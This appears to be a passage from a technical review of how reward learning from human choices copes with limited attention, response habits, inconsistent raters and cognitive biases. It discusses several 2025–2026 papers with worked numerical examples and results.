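Recent work has mostly relaxed the assumption that one β applies to every choice. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) lets β depend on how much attention a person pays to a comparison, and adds a term, η, for habits such as favouring the answer on the left. The log odds of choosing A over B are then η + β(R(A) − R(B)). If Maya chooses A 80% of the time, her log odds are about 1.39. She may prefer A, but she may also prefer B by one unit, with β = 1 and η = 2.39, because 2.39 − 1 = 1.39.

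Xing proves that choices alone can't separate values, attention and habits, however many choices the learner sees. If the learner assumes that there are no such habits and that β is never negative, this weak form of charity lets it infer which of two options is better but not by how much. For example, people may choose two chatbot answers equally often because the answers are equally good or because one contains an error that few people notice.

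Varying attention can even make the standard method reverse a ranking. Suppose A is the best of three answers, B is next and C is worst. People choose A over B 60% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, but C's faults are obvious next to B, so they choose B over C 88% of the time. Most people choose the better answer in every comparison. But if each pair is compared equally often, B wins 64% of its comparisons and A only 60%, so the standard method ranks B first.

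Xing also examined about 15,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different AI models. No single set of scores could fully explain the votes. The part that didn't fit accounted for 4.2% of the pattern, compared with an average of 2.5% from chance alone, a small but statistically significant difference. The mismatch may not come from limited attention, since the votes combine many people and questions.

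Other researchers doubt that every choice expresses a preference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that when a fully rational person has to choose between options they can't compare, their choices will look like mistakes. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined people's ratings of harmful content. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority's verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistent raters may have no settled view, but excluding them still means deciding whose answers to trust.

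Different kinds of evidence can remove some of the ambiguity. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that choices between pairs of answers can't determine both the average value of an answer and how much opinions of it vary. Asking people whether each answer meets two fixed standards can determine both, if the model's assumed form is right. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning what to do, whereas in most earlier models a person's way of choosing stays the same.

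The most direct attempt to correct for fallacies is *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), by Horter, Markham and colleagues. They used problems designed to produce errors, including versions of the Linda problem and the gambler's fallacy, and created training data in which the biased answer was chosen three times out of four. A language model judged how likely each choice was to reflect a bias, and the learner used a β closer to 0 for choices judged more likely to be biased.

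With a fixed β, the trained system gave the unbiased answer only about 1.8% of the time on the larger set of problems. Changing the fixed value made no real difference, because at any positive β the learner treats the more popular answer as better. With the adjustable β, the system gave the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training.

The adjustable β stays between 0 and 1, so the learner may ignore a suspicious choice but never treats it as evidence that the person wanted the opposite. Even this learner keeps the weak form of charity in that respect.

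The method works only where the judge can identify the bias. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, the share of unbiased answers rose by over 80 percentage points. For the four that it identified less than 55% of the time, the share rose by at most one point. Horter and colleagues found that the judge got some kinds of bias systematically backwards. They used 20 labelled examples of each kind to decide when to reverse its scores, so the method still needed people to label which answers were mistakes.

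Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They reply that they do so only where long-running experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This reply is strong for the Linda problem but weaker for Allais's choices, where "correcting" people would mean assuming that Savage was right.
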